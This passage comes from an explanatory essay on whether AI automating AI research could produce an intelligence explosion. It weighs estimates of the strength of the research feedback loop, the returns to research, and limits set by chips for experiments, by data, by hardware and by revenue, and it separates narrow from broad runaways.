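Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute. Cunningham and colleagues, who all belong to the institute, estimated a shortfall of less than a factor of two.

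The uplift could account for most of a gap that size. A loop that has to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The table gives 0.19 both for Greenblatt's estimate and for the fourfold uplift applied to a third of the effort, so Naam's range is reasonable for the models of early 2026 if one doubts the staff surveys. Under METR's estimate for October, the loop would have to become about three times stronger.

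Naam also argues that nothing in the record looks like runaway acceleration, that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep it up. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites a related finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has taken more resources than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

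Naam's argument about resources is his strongest, because a return to research of about 1 means that research effort has had to triple every year to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. His argument about acceleration has held up poorly. He wrote in September, before METR had published its analysis of Anthropic's unreleased models, and Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in most of its measures. A defender of Naam can still say, as Noahpinion does, that METR's result relies on Anthropic's own index and on data nobody else can see.

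Even with a shortfall of five, the loop could reach the threshold soon. The effect of AI on research productivity was hard to distinguish from zero in early 2025, so it has already grown by a large factor. If it kept rising as AI took over more of the work, a few more generations of AI might be enough. Naam admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

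### If AI did all the research

These figures describe laboratories where people still do much of the work. If AI did all of it, the loop could be much stronger, because doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If AI labour were the only input to research, research effort would double too, and the last two numbers in the formula would multiply to 1. The outcome would then depend only on whether the return to research was above 1.

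Several studies use this test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among those that find software progress doesn't accelerate without such an additional loop. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 20 others, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That paper calls the return r and takes its values from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose best estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

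Chan and colleagues work out what those values imply, assuming that algorithmic efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Using the average of the estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. After roughly a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The speed of this acceleration depends heavily on the starting figures. A doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold growth a year, compared with threefold in the other calculation. At the threefold rate, the same acceleration would take about two years and five months.

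The average estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, which is odd because duplicated work should keep the factor at two or less. In Jones's model, r is the ratio λ/β, and it determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. The same r of about 1.4 could come from a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5. Progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and seven months, even if doubling times started at 4.5 months.

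It is also uncertain whether r is above 1. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a feedback loop that fizzles out. Chan and colleagues list further doubts. The estimates measure labour by counting people who have published papers. They come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips, which would make r too high. They also mostly ignore improvements made after pre-training, which would make r too low. Nobody has tested models of this kind at growth rates far above a few per cent a year.

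The authors are more confident that AI will do much more of the research. They note that the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that if this trend continues, it will reach tasks that take several months by mid-2028. The forecast would still hold if the trend slowed somewhat. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every three months gives a horizon of almost four years of full-time work by June 2028, and doubling every four months gives about nine months. But the older rate of one doubling every seven months gives only about five weeks. The authors call the extrapolation tentative and don't predict full automation within a few years, but they ask readers to take the possibility seriously.

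Automation could also greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so the company's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

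### Chips for experiments

According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and the other 90% for experiments. If AI gave a laboratory 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have one hundredth as much computing power as before. How much research would speed up depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments.

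If research labour grows 100-fold while the supply of chips stays fixed, the effect on research speed depends on how well labour can replace computation. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of computation to test, the additional researchers do not speed up research, because the chips were already fully used. If labour can partly replace computation, and accounts for a third of research effort, research becomes about 4.6 times as fast. If labour can replace computation almost completely, research might run nearly 100 times as fast.

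In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which of these is closest to the truth by studying changes in the relative cost of staff and chips. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift towards whichever has become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

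Better algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computation as the final training run. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory can run only a fixed number of these tests each year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency improves both the test models and the final model, but it doesn't allow more tests. However, researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and a huge AI workforce might find ways to do so more often. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

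Laboratories could investigate the strength of the feedback loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, much more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

The same question affects how to interpret METR's findings at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some researchers at rival companies attribute the acceleration to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than capabilities. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but that confidence does not extend to chips bought for experiments or for running AI assistants. The more the acceleration depended on those chips, the less evidence it provides about how the loop would work with a fixed supply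 of chips.

### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of chips for training could also hold back the loop. In a 2025 paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in pre-training had been about 2.5 times a year for large models but only about 1.5 times for small ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for example, improves large models far more than small ones. If many new algorithms are like this, they will help much less in a laboratory that can't get more chips.

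Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 50 and T is 100, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing until T grows. An AI workforce might discover much better algorithms and have to wait years for the chips needed to run them.

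But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed stock of chips, though an AI workforce limited to such a stock would have a strong reason to. University researchers, who have far fewer chips, already do some of this work. Past data therefore can't show how much progress such methods could bring.

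Training also takes time, and for the largest models it can take three months or more. As Ord argues, the length of each cycle limits how explosive the growth can be. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. A shortage of human data could therefore stop the feedback loop even if there were plenty of researchers and chips.

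How serious this is depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text and more carefully prepared post-training material. Filtering probably brings only a one-time gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could take over preparing post-training data and help design the environments in which models practise.

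Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes these environments as something like video games for AI, where a model can make billions of attempts and earn points for good results. They are easiest to build for programming, because a computer can check the answers and the companies already employ the experts. In the optimists' scenario, AI trained this way first automates research on software, then discovers how to learn as efficiently as humans do, and then needs very little data to learn everything else. The second step is the doubtful one, because more practice in the same environments wouldn't necessarily lead to a better way of learning. According to Transformer, finding one will probably take new paradigms.

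### Hardware and the money to buy it

Laboratories may not be limited to a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve its own software, improve the design of chips, and help produce more chips. The software loop alone might drive a "software intelligence explosion", the software and chip-design loops together an "AI-technology" one, and all three a "full-stack" one.

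Each loop strengthens the feedback but runs more slowly than the last. A better chip design has to wait for a factory to make the chips, and producing many more chips takes new factories and power stations. If chip output doubled each year while software stood still, the number of AI systems doing research would also double each year, and they would speed up the next expansion of chip production. As with Kremer's account of population growth, whether this counts as a runaway depends on what the loop includes, in this case the factories.

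Revenue from AI could pay for its expansion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips that earn still more. This is an extreme case, but ordinary revenue can also pay for expansion, and AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

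Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a longer version of their condition, based on the general theory by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. It requires the strengths of the loops to add up to more than 1. The strength of the simplest money loop, in which revenue buys chips for training, is 6.5 times the fraction by which one ECI point increases a company's budget.

They leave the calibration for later work, but a rough estimate is possible. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took about 15 months. At threefold growth a year, revenue would have risen about fourfold in that time, or roughly 9% per point, which would give the money loop a strength of about 0.56. The research loop has the same strength if we use the staff's fourfold uplift. The two strengths add up to about 1.1, just over the threshold.

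This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that better models caused all the growth in revenue, and it uses the uncorrected staff survey. Laboratories also pay for most of their chips with investors' money, and extra money buys fewer chips if everyone is bidding for them. Todd notes that the price of renting computing power, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Still, revenue could accelerate AI progress even if the research loop fell well short of sustaining itself, though this wouldn't be a runaway in the sense used here.

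Such growth would also run into limits sooner than growth in software would. If spending on AI started at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year, it would exceed the country's entire output in the fifth year, unless AI had made the economy much larger by then. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion.

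### A runaway in some tasks only

For the research loop to sustain itself, AI has to get better at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones fall far behind.

Suppose the loop through narrow capabilities has a total strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve at a rising rate. At first, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% better at running a business. But this benefit shrinks by 0.3% with every 1% improvement, because better algorithms can't supply the missing experience of how businesses work. In this model, the strength for broad capabilities is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9. Because that is below 1, AI would improve at business more and more slowly while its research skill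 improved faster and faster.

This is plausible because the research loop runs mostly on tasks that a computer can check, while fields such as biology depend on slow, expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues can imagine AI solving famous problems in mathematics and finding new materials by computer while progress in messier fields stays slow. Judging by the tasks in Anthropic's index, much of the acceleration METR measured may already be narrow in this way.

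The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the feedback loop in AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, at which AI suddenly became very good, because both reward persistence in working through many fairly easy ideas. The comparison suits work such as speeding up a program, but it is less convincing for deciding which large model to train next, where one test can take months and cost a great deal of money.

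Some evidence suggests AI is improving at research judgement too. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which Claude and human researchers chose what to do next in a project. Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project. In a statement ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

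A narrow runaway might also stop on its own, because AI will probably be much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take equally long, and AI can speed up only one of them. The feedback loop may pass the threshold at first, then fall back below it once the other process takes up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

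Narrow progress could become broad if the research system discovered a method that works in many fields. One proposed candidate is an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. An AI system optimized only for benchmark scores might find such a method, which would then work in hospitals and factories as well. But a system that could learn a surgeon's job from 100 operations would still have to wait for those operations to take place.
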